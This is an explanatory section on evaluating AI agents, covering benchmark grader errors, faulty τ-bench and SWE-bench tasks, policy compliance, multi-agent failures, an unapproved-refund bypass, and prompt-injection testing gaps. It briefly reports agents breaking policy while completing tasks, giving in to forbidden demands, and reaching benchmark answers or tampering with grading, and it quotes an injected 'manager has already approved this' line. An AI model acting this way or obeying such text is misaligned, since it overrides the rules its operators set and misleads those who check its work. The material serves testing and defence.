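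### How grader errors combine

Let s be the agent's true success rate, r the share of successes that the grader rejects, and a the share of failures that it accepts. The benchmark then reports

score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

Suppose an agent resolves 80 of 100 complaints, and the grader rejects 5% of successes and accepts 20% of failures. The grader passes 76 of the 80 resolved complaints and 4 of the 20 unresolved ones, so the score is 80%. The score is correct only because the four wrong rejections and four wrong acceptances cancel out. Developers usually investigate failures first. If they correct the wrong rejections but never check the passes, the score rises to 84%, four points above the true rate.

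With these error rates, the errors cancel only when the agent's true success rate is 80%:

| True success rate | Score | Share of recorded failures that were really successes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 6% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 91.3% | 54% |

Grading errors make the score too high for weak agents and too low for strong ones. As agents improve, these errors account for a larger share of recorded failures, so many faults can turn up in an audit of the tasks that the best agents still fail, even if the benchmark is fairly accurate. Repeating the runs doesn't correct much of this, because a wrong answer key rejects the same correct answer every time.

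### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 in their study of 15 models, but they also ran all 50 to see how much the errors affected the results. On the 26 clean tasks, accuracy was significantly higher for all agents, and predictability, especially calibration, improved for almost all of them.

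Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make a good agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent resolves all 50 tasks correctly and reports 90% confidence each time. If the key is wrong for 24 tasks, the agent's measured accuracy is 52%, which is 38 points below its confidence. On the 26 tasks where the key is right, its accuracy is 100%, which is 10 points above its confidence.

Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve on the clean tasks. One likely reason is that failing a faulty task five times out of five counts as perfect consistency, so removing the task can lower an agent's consistency score.

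Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, audited the same 50 tasks before they learned of the Amazon audit. They found faults in 25 tasks, including 20 that the Amazon audit also found faulty. In nine of the 25, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. In one task, a tool that should upgrade a passenger's cabin changes only the price.

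Across 13 agents, the average pass^5, the rate at which an agent passes a task five times in a row, was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The average on the 25 faulty tasks must therefore have been about 1.6%.

Some of this increase may come from how the researchers looked for faults. Although they checked each task by hand, they began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are faulty. They also examined only failed runs, so they could not find tasks on which the grader accepts bad work.

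Some tasks have no single right answer. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found seven airline tasks on which the policy supports more than one action. For example, passengers can't change a basic economy flight, but they can upgrade to a cabin that allows changes. The policy doesn't state whether an agent may upgrade a passenger and then change the flight. The next version, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. The instructions for one task now allow this workaround and those for another forbid it, but the policy is as vague as before.

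### Passing by doing nothing

An agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while one based on GPT-4o passes 35%, according to Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In the tasks that the first agent passes, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checks only that the database is unchanged. *Veritas* (2026) identifies the same weakness in τ²-bench, where the grader can't distinguish a correct run from one that does nothing on 24 airline tasks.

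Tasks that call for a refusal are useful because an agent that gives in to the customer fails them. But a score of 40% means little if an agent that does nothing scores 38%. If 30 of a retailer's 100 complaints call for a polite refusal, the retailer should also check that the agent looked up the order and explained the refusal.

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help developers avoid such problems. The first part covers task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The second covers outcome validity, which means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent succeeded. The third covers reporting, including whether developers estimate the effects of flaws they can't remove.

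Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including GAIA and SWE-bench. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. These problems made some scores too high and others too low. KernelBench, in which agents write programs for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied the numbers in the input but not the input's shape. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, 13 of 46 web browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

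Some benchmarks also let agents reach the answers or interfere with the grading, so an agent can score well without doing the work. In an audit, Princeton University's reliability team closed three routes by which its agents could reach GAIA's answers. The team also found that a missing software component had made the agents fail every task with an Excel file, which lowered their scores.

### SWE-bench Verified

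SWE-bench Verified uses each project's own tests to grade patches, so a wrong patch counts as a success if the tests miss the fault. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found wrong patches passing on 5.2% of the tasks. Because many agents have similar scores, these errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests imports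 a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't ask for.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that this is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. They may contain further errors, especially tests that accept bad patches, since a model passes those tasks easily.

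An agent that solved every sound task and failed all 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score had already reached 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit in February 2026, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Better programming could therefore raise the best score only a little further.

Some agents pass flawed tasks because the answers were in their models' training data, a problem called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, its reasoning included a parameter that is missing from the task description but appears in the project's later release notes. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. A model that has memorized the fix can supply the unstated details that the strict tests require, so contamination can hide the effect of a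 bad test.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. By that estimate, an agent that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the agent that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests probably explain some of those passes. Human reviewers judged that tests accepting incomplete fixes were the main problem with 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

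### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A patch can pass the tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports how four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified judged 296 patches by AI agents. METR, which evaluates AI models, did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

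Maintainers also don't always agree on whether to accept a good patch. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that their projects had adopted, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and scaled the agents' results to match. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The agents' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

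Some rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, and those are grader errors. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so the tests were wrong less often than the rejection rate of about half suggests. The agents also couldn't revise their work after a review, as a human programmer would. Whether a working but untidy patch completes the task depends on whether the user wants a repaired program or code that others can maintain. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so more recent models might do better.

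METR found much less evidence that tests reject good patches. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and would have accepted a patch for only one task (3.7%). OpenAI's figure was 59.4%, but OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and it counted a task as flawed if its tests could reject a correct patch, whether or not an agent had written one. METR's sample was also small, so the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

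### Completion under policy

An agent can do what the user asked and still do harm. In one task from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a user asks an agent to move a meeting with people from other companies to 11 a.m. If the agent also sends those people new invitations, it does something the user didn't authorise, but a grader that checks only the meeting time would pass it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem at MontyCloud, a cloud management company, where agents completed their tasks without following policy and the existing checks didn't detect this.

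Completion under policy gives credit for a task only if the agent finished it and broke no rules. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, define it as

CuP = (1/T) Σ Cₜ · Nₜ

where T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completed task t, and Nₜ is 1 if it broke no rules on that task. Both are otherwise 0. The benchmark has 375 tasks in three web applications, with rules such as asking the user before deleting a record. Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% within the rules, so about 38% of their completed tasks involved a violation. With a single rule in force, completion under policy was 18.2%. With five or more, it was 7.1%.

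WebVoyager completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% within the rules, the smallest gap of the three agents. Levy and colleagues attribute the small gap to the agent's weakness, since it seldom got far enough into a task for the rules to apply.

The retailer could be misled in the same way. Suppose agent A makes 50 refund decisions and breaks the refund rules in 15, and the grader counts all 15 complaints as resolved. Agent B usually fails before it reaches a decision. It makes only four and breaks the rules in two, and the grader counts one of those two complaints as resolved. The gap between plain completion and completion under policy is 15 points for A and 1 point for B, but A breaks the rules in 30% of its decisions and B in 50%. To compare these rates, the retailer has to count how often each agent reached a situation that a rule covers.

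Some benchmarks test only part of the policy an agent is supposed to follow. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) used two AI judges to estimate how much of the airline's policy the τ³-bench tasks test. Their estimates were 31% and 46%, so an agent could ignore many of the rules without losing a point. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 valid τ-bench tasks in which the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

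Measuring compliance alone would favour agents that do very little. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the model that most often obeyed prohibitions did so on 95.2% of the tasks that included them, but ranked 14th of 16 overall. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) reports 44 runs on τ²-bench after a policy change. In 28 of them, the agent never attempted a forbidden action the researchers were monitoring, but it completed the task in only 10 of those 28.

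Rules can also make a task impossible. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under security restrictions, checks for this by running the benchmark's own solution under the strictest rules before interpreting any agent's results. If that solution fails, the researchers try to write one that obeys the rules. Without this check, a benchmark could penalise an agent for correctly refusing to continue.

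### What a flawed score can still show

Many of these errors can be fixed. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark in which one check had treated signs of an attempted attack as proof that the attack had worked. The repairs removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. AI models can reduce the work of auditing benchmarks, though they still need supervision. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find faulty τ-bench tasks, it flagged 23 of the 25 they had identified, along with 12 that they considered sound.

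Comparisons between agents can survive errors that make every score wrong. If the grader has the same error rates for two agents, the formula gives

score₁ − score₂ = (1 − r − a)(s₁ − s₂)

With the earlier rates of 5% and 20%, a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.5 points. The better agent still scores higher, but the retailer would need about 1.8 times as many complaints to detect the smaller difference.

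Contamination may come close to meeting this condition when two frameworks use the same model, because both agents then rely on what the same model memorized. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated tasks from the results of leading coding agents. Scores fell by up to 11.8% of their value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark. But on Multi-SWE-bench, the drop differed by at most 3.3 percentage points between frameworks with the same model, so contamination inflated the scores much more than it changed the comparison between frameworks.

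Other errors affect some agents more than others. When Cao removed the seven ambiguous tasks from τ²-bench, GPT-5's score rose by 4.5 points, while the scores of Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 rose by less than one point. The order of the three models stayed the same, but GPT-5's lead over Kimi-K2-Thinking grew from 12.5 to 16.2 points. If Kimi-K2-Thinking had started 2 points ahead, the same correction would have put GPT-5 ahead. A grader that accepts only one output format can also favour the framework that happens to produce it, as with OpenClaw's unusable patches.

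Even a flawed benchmark tests the assembled agent, which scripted tests don't. METR recommends treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence. In the earlier comparison of seven frameworks, ordinary grader errors could easily explain the difference between fixing 49% and 54% of the bugs, but are much less likely to explain the difference between 3% and 53%.

The retailer can check its own grader in a day or two. It should first run an agent that does nothing, which should fail every complaint that calls for action, and then enter the correct solutions by hand, which should all pass. After testing a real agent, it should read some of the passes as well as the failures. Suppose the agent passes 70 of 100 complaints. Staff read all 30 failures and find six good answers, then read half of the 70 passes and find two bad ones. That suggests about four of the 70 passes were bad, so the agent's true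 success rate on these complaints is about 72%.

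## Whether evidence about components carries over to the whole system

Running hundreds of complaints and checking the grades by hand takes time, so the retailer might prefer to test the agent's parts separately and calculate how well the whole will work. The usual calculation, the product rule, assumes that steps fail independently and that one failure spoils the task. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. For twenty steps at 99% each, this is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. To succeed on 99% of twenty-step tasks, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

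The rule is useful for showing that reliable parts can make an unreliable agent, but it predicts an agent's reliability poorly because agents violate its assumptions in ways that can make the estimate too high or too low.

### Why the product rule is often wrong

Steps don't fail independently when they share a cause. An agent that misreads a complaint may look up the wrong order, apply the wrong policy and refund the wrong amount. Those are three failed steps but only one spoiled task, so the agent succeeds on more tasks than the rule predicts. A later step can also repair an earlier one, for example when the refund tool rejects a wrong order number and the model looks it up again. These are the results for twenty steps that each succeed 99% of the time:

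| How the failures behave | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|
| No two failures fall on the same task | 80% |
| Failures are independent | 82% |
| Failures are independent, and later steps repair four in five | 96% |
| All failures fall on the same tasks | 99% |

None of these figures is far below 82%. If an assembled agent succeeds on only half its tasks, its steps are probably no longer succeeding 99% of the time. Developers often measure that rate with clean inputs, but in the assembled agent each step receives whatever the previous step produced. A tool that finds parcels by order number may pass every test and still fail whenever the model sends it a customer number.

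Shared causes of failure matter more when developers rely on several agents to catch each other's mistakes. If three agents are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 97% of the time when they fail independently, but only 90% when they all make the same mistakes. Discussion between agents can make the problem worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticised one another's views and suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident forecast without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

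The product rule also doesn't hold for an agent with a lasting memory, because earlier tasks can affect later ones. Suppose an agent with an empty memory handles 99.9% of complaints correctly, but after one complaint in 1,000 it saves a false note, such as a wrong return deadline. If each false note makes the agent mishandle 1% of later complaints and nobody deletes the notes, it will mishandle about 1% of complaints for this reason after 1,000 complaints, and about 9.5% after 10,000. The agent would still score 99.9% on a benchmark that clears its memory before each task.

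Akshathala and colleagues give a similar example from cloud management, where an agent may store a server's new settings without removing the outdated ones, leaving conflicting entries. They recommend checking that new information replaces the old and measuring how long updates take to reach every agent.

### Failures between agents

The best-known study of how teams of agents fail is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types, in three groups. The examples in the last column are invented.

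| Group | Share of failures | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent loses the start of the conversation and asks for the order number again |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | The refund agent ignores a warning from the agent that checked the order |
| Task verification | 23.5% | The last agent closes the complaint without checking that the refund went through |

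Misalignment between agents, which accounts for about a third of the failures, is the hardest kind to find by testing one agent at a time, because several types of it occur only when two agents exchange messages. Tests of single agents could catch some of the other failures, such as a lost conversation history.

The reliability of these shares depends on the labels. Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Human experts reached 0.88, but on only 15 traces. A language model labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the experts was 94%, with a kappa of 0.77. At those values, chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, presumably because most types of failure are absent from most traces. The labels are therefore good enough to show that all three groups are common, but not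 to draw conclusions from small differences between the shares. Labelling a failure also doesn't prove that the task would have succeeded without it.

The agents in the study used models such as the GPT-4 series and Claude 3.7, which are now old. Research from 2026 supports the general categories better than the exact percentages. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) classified failed runs of agents that can consult a stronger model, using the same 14 failure types. On SWE-bench, verification failures were still common. When the agent didn't decide for itself when to consult, it often ignored the advice, which was a new problem. Testing the advisor alone would not have revealed this. On τ²-bench, failures between agents were less prominent.

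*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) developed its own categories from 3,211 failed runs. A random sample of 50 runs was enough to cover all 6 broad categories and all 11 narrower ones, but only 81% of the 26 most specific labels, and it took 2,000 runs to cover 99% of those labels. A retailer that reads 50 failed runs should therefore see most of the main problems, but may need to read more to recognise them, because the runs in this experiment were already labelled.

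Some failures depend on who the agents work for. The retailer's agent and the courier's agent serve different companies and can't see each other's records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams like this and finds that some failures arise only when agents have separate owners or private information. Three of Cemri and colleagues' failure types, including the loss of conversation history, don't arise in these teams because each agent keeps its own context. A list of failures from one kind of team is therefore incomplete for another.

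### Who checks whose work

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) tested how the arrangement of a team of agents affects its results. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using models from three companies on four benchmarks. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system combines their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns and reviews the work. In a decentralised team, the agents talk directly to each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk directly. The study covered 180 combinations, all with the same prompts, tools and total token budget.

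Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and centralised teams 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the orchestrator in a centralised team, which can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. In an independent team, the system combines the outputs without reviewing them first.

These multipliers can't simply be ratios of failed tasks, because if a single agent fails on 10% of tasks, no team can fail on more than ten times as many. How the two structures rank is more useful than the exact multipliers, and the ranking fits the earlier calculation, in which repairing four in five errors raised success from 82% to 96%.

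Whether a team helped depended on the task. Centralised teams did 80.9% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can research different questions at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Part of that loss comes from the fixed token budget, which the agents had to share and partly use for messages, so the drop might be smaller for a company willing to pay for more tokens.

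*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, by the same researchers, extended the study to 260 combinations and six benchmarks. The formula for predicting performance explained 37% of the variation, down from 51%, but still picked the best structure in 87% of new cases. The effect of error amplification passed a stricter statistical test (p = 0.030). The most robust predictor of whether a team of agents would help was how well a single agent did alone. Above a threshold that the first version of the study put at about 45%, adding agents was unlikely to help. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of further tests on two programming benchmarks.

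Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule, not a universal law. By that rule, a retailer whose single agent already resolves 72% of complaints shouldn't expect adding more agents to help much, though the retailer would have to test this on its own complaints.

### Four passing tests and one unapproved refund

Components can also combine to do something that no one authorised. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined the code, settings, documentation and tests of 157 open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026. Each project had at least 100 GitHub stars. Some of the tests they looked for concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent will read.

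| Kind of test | Projects that have it |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt-injection or similar adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) |

The figure in the last row is low partly because not every project needs such tests. But Dai and colleagues identified 45 projects in which outside text might influence a later action, and report that 97.8% of the affected projects (apparently 44 of the 45) have no adversarial tests. One they list is Browser Use, the web-browsing agent. Its tests check that it blocks forbidden websites and removes passwords from saved pages, but the reviewers found no test of whether a hostile page could steer the agent.

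They also found 123 projects (78.3%) in which an action that requires a check in ordinary use might be available through another mode, such as an automatic mode or a programming interface. An invented example from the retailer shows how this can happen. Refunds above $100 need an employee's approval, and four components each have a test:

| Component | What its test checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
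| Chat interface | The agent pauses a $150 refund until an employee approves it | Pass |
| Queue | An unfinished complaint comes out exactly as it went in | Pass |
| Night job | The agent finishes every complaint in the queue without waiting for anyone | Pass |
| Refund tool | The right amount goes to the right card, once | Pass |

At 6 p.m. a customer asks for a $150 refund. The chat interface pauses the refund for approval, but the employees have gone home, so the complaint goes into the queue as unfinished. At midnight the night job restarts the agent. The model correctly concludes that the customer is owed $150 and calls the refund tool. The tool pays the refund without anyone's approval, because only the chat interface checks for it.

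The product rule does not detect this failure. When all four components always pass their tests, the product of their pass rates is 100%, yet the agent breaks the refund rule every time a large refund waits overnight. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points to earlier safety research on accidents like this, in which every component works as designed.

An integration test could catch the fault without a real model. The tester scripts the refund request, leaves the approval unanswered, runs the night job and checks that no money has moved. The hard part is thinking of that route, so Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the action it protects instead of to an interface. If the refund tool itself checks for an approval, the same check covers the chat, the night job and any route that developers add later. Dai and colleagues also recommend a test that fails if someone removes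 the check.

The refund tool should check for the approval in a record that the model can't change. If it relies on the model to report the approval, a customer could write "the manager has already approved this" in the complaint, and the model might report that as an approval.

The survey does not show how many projects have a fault like this, because Dai and colleagues recorded what they could see in each repository, not proven vulnerabilities. Of the 123 projects with a possible second route, 114 have some kind of approval control, but the count doesn't show whether the control covers both routes or works at all. The researchers settled unclear cases by discussion and did not measure how often they agreed before that. The popular open-source projects in the sample may also differ from companies' private systems.

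### Running the whole system and tracing each agent

MASEval, the evaluation library by Emde and colleagues, runs the whole system on each benchmark task and keeps a separate message history for each agent. A developer can therefore see what information the refund agent had when it acted and what the order agent had failed to pass on.

Emde and colleagues built the same agent designs in smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, ran them with three models of similar price, and found a failure that depended on the combination of model and framework. Smolagents requires a tool call at every step, and GPT-5-mini responded by repeatedly asking the user questions. The benchmark allowed five questions. After that, the tool returned a maximum-turns error, but GPT-5-mini kept rewording its question and calling the tool again, up to 23 times. Neither the other models in smolagents nor GPT-5-mini in the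 other two frameworks did this.

With GPT-5-mini, smolagents had the lowest score of the three frameworks on travel tasks (59.8%) but the highest on mortgage tasks (85.8%). The agent often reached its goal eventually, but used at least ten times as many tokens as other models. A developer who read only the completion rates might have chosen this combination for mortgage tasks and discovered the high token use only when billed.

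Per-agent traces help only if someone reads them or writes a test for what they should contain. MASEval's developers have tested it with up to five agents, so it may need changes to work with more.

### A test for an agent that gives different answers

A prompt change may make an agent slightly worse, and a single run can't show it. AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing library, runs the same scenario many times. The agent passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate is at or above a chosen threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs gets an inconclusive result, because its interval runs from about 79% to 96%. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the lower end rises just above 85% and the agent passes.

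AgentAssay can also use a sequential test, which saves runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%. The test keeps a ratio that starts at 1 and measures how much better the results fit 80% than 90%.

- After a success, it multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.
- After a failure, it multiplies the ratio by 0.2/0.1, or 2.
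- If the ratio falls to 0.105 or below, the agent passes.
- If the ratio reaches 18 or more, the agent fails.

The retailer accepts a 5% chance of failing an agent that is still at 90% and a 10% chance of passing one that has dropped to 80%, so the limits are 0.10/0.95 and 0.90/0.05.

Twenty successes in a row lower the ratio to 0.095, so the agent passes. With one early failure, it needs 25 successes, or 26 runs in all. Five failures in a row raise the ratio to 32, and the agent fails.

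Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 runs for the sequential test, whether the agent's pass rate is 90% or 80%, and 190 runs for a test with a fixed number of runs. The paper's worked example gives 109 runs for the fixed test and 34 for the sequential test when the agent has dropped to 80%, but neither number follows from the formulas. The earlier estimate of about 100 runs per scenario, and the cost based on it, may therefore be too low for a fixed test.

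The mathematics of sequential testing is well established, but the evidence that AgentAssay finds faults in real agents is much weaker. Bhardwaj spent $227 on 7,605 runs with five models but did not deliberately make any agent worse. In the comparison of testing methods, every agent kept a success rate of 100%, so the tests based on success rates had no drop to detect.

AgentAssay also reduces each run to a "fingerprint", a list of numbers such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. Tests on these fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time. But the experiments had no planted faults, and a change such as longer answers doesn't necessarily make an agent worse, so this result doesn't show how often the method would detect a real fault. Bhardwaj is preparing experiments with planted faults.

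The paper also reports a 100% cost saving from analysing stored runs instead of making new ones. Stored runs can show that an agent has already broken a rule but, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, not whether a new version is worse, because they include no runs of that version.

### Planting faults between components

Fault injection can measure how often later steps repair an earlier mistake, which the product rule leaves out. Suppose one agent sorts the complaints and passes an order number to the refund agent. The tester intercepts the message, changes order 1001 to order 1002 and lets the system continue. If, in 70 of 100 runs, the refund agent detects that the name on the order doesn't match the customer's and corrects the mistake, the system's repair rate for this kind of fault is 70%. The tester can also drop the message, delay it, send it twice or replace it with yesterday's version.

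The results depend on which faults the tester plants. In the earlier reliability tests, the faults affected a single agent's tools, and the agent saw an error in only about 2% of calls because of automatic retries. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that researchers have started to develop fault injection for teams of agents. But no method yet covers tools, memory, messages between agents and security together, and current frameworks rarely give testers a way to plant faults, so a tester may have to write the code that intercepts the messages.

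Besides the repair rate, the retailer needs to know how often errors occur. If the sorting agent sends a wrong order number in 1% of complaints and the refund agent misses 30% of those errors, 0.3% of complaints will end with the wrong order refunded. Fault injection can provide the 30% figure, but the 1% has to come from runs on real complaints.

### Watching the agent in use

Monitoring records what the agent does for real customers, including requests and faults that testers didn't anticipate. It can't rely on crashes to reveal problems, because *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that wrong runs often finish without any error signal. Several AI judges examining the same results disagreed about what caused the failures, so a model's explanation of what went wrong is an unreliable basis for an alarm.

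The policy violations that Akshathala and colleagues reported at MontyCloud were similarly hidden, because they appeared only while the agents were running. The researchers therefore examined the path as well as the result, including whether the agent consulted the policy before acting, ran the required diagnostic checks and gave its tools the right parameters. In three scenarios based on the company's work, the agents had completed their tasks by ordinary measures, but this method found many failures, particularly in tool use and memory retrieval.

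Some of these checks can be exact. The retailer can compare its payments with its approval records every morning, which would reveal the unapproved $150 refund without a model or a judge. To find other problems, employees need to read a sample of complaints. If they review 50 random complaints a day and the agent's success rate falls from 93% to 71%, the expected number of bad answers in the sample rises from 3.5 to 14.5, which they would probably notice on the first day. A fall to 91% adds only one bad answer a day, and they would need about a month to detect it reliably.

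Monitoring detects these failures only after they happen. That may be acceptable for a late reply to a customer, but not for an action the retailer can't undo.

### Memory, model updates and other companies' tools

An agent can change after it passes its tests even if its developers don't touch the code. Changes caused by lasting memory are the hardest to test for, because the problems may take months to build up. MASEval sets up the agents again for each task, so it won't reveal these problems unless someone designs a task that carries the memory over. AgentAssay's calculations assume that every run is independent, which is false if one run leaves notes for the next. A tester could plant a false note and count how many later complaints the agent mishandles because of it, but would still have to guess how often the agent writes false notes itself. Monitoring will eventually detect the bad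 answers, but to trace them to their source, the retailer also needs a record of which notes the agent read each time and when it wrote them.

Model providers can also update a model without notice. Bhardwaj illustrates this with an invented support agent whose accuracy falls from 93% on Monday to 71% on Wednesday. The sequential test described above would detect a drop that large after about 25 runs on average, which would cost the retailer between about $1 and $9 at the earlier estimate. But many teams run their tests only when they change their code, and a provider's update doesn't change that code. The retailer would have to run the test on a schedule, and the results would still cover only the scenarios in the test. If the provider updates the model during a test, the runs before and after the update no longer measure the same agent.

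Other companies' tools can change in ways that tests with mocks can't detect, because the mock keeps returning the old answer. Suppose the courier starts using "delivered" for parcels that have reached a local depot. The message still has the right format, so the conformance tests pass, but the retailer's agent starts telling customers that their parcels have arrived when they haven't. The retailer could detect the change by sending the courier's tool a daily request about a parcel whose location an employee has checked.

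A courier's server might also add a tool that lets the agent cancel deliveries. Dai and colleagues found 137 projects in which an added plugin, skill or server might give the agent new powers that its developers hadn't reviewed. The retailer can block any tool whose name, description or schema differs from the version it tested. That would stop the cancellation tool but not the new meaning of "delivered", which the courier could introduce without changing the tool's name, description or schema.
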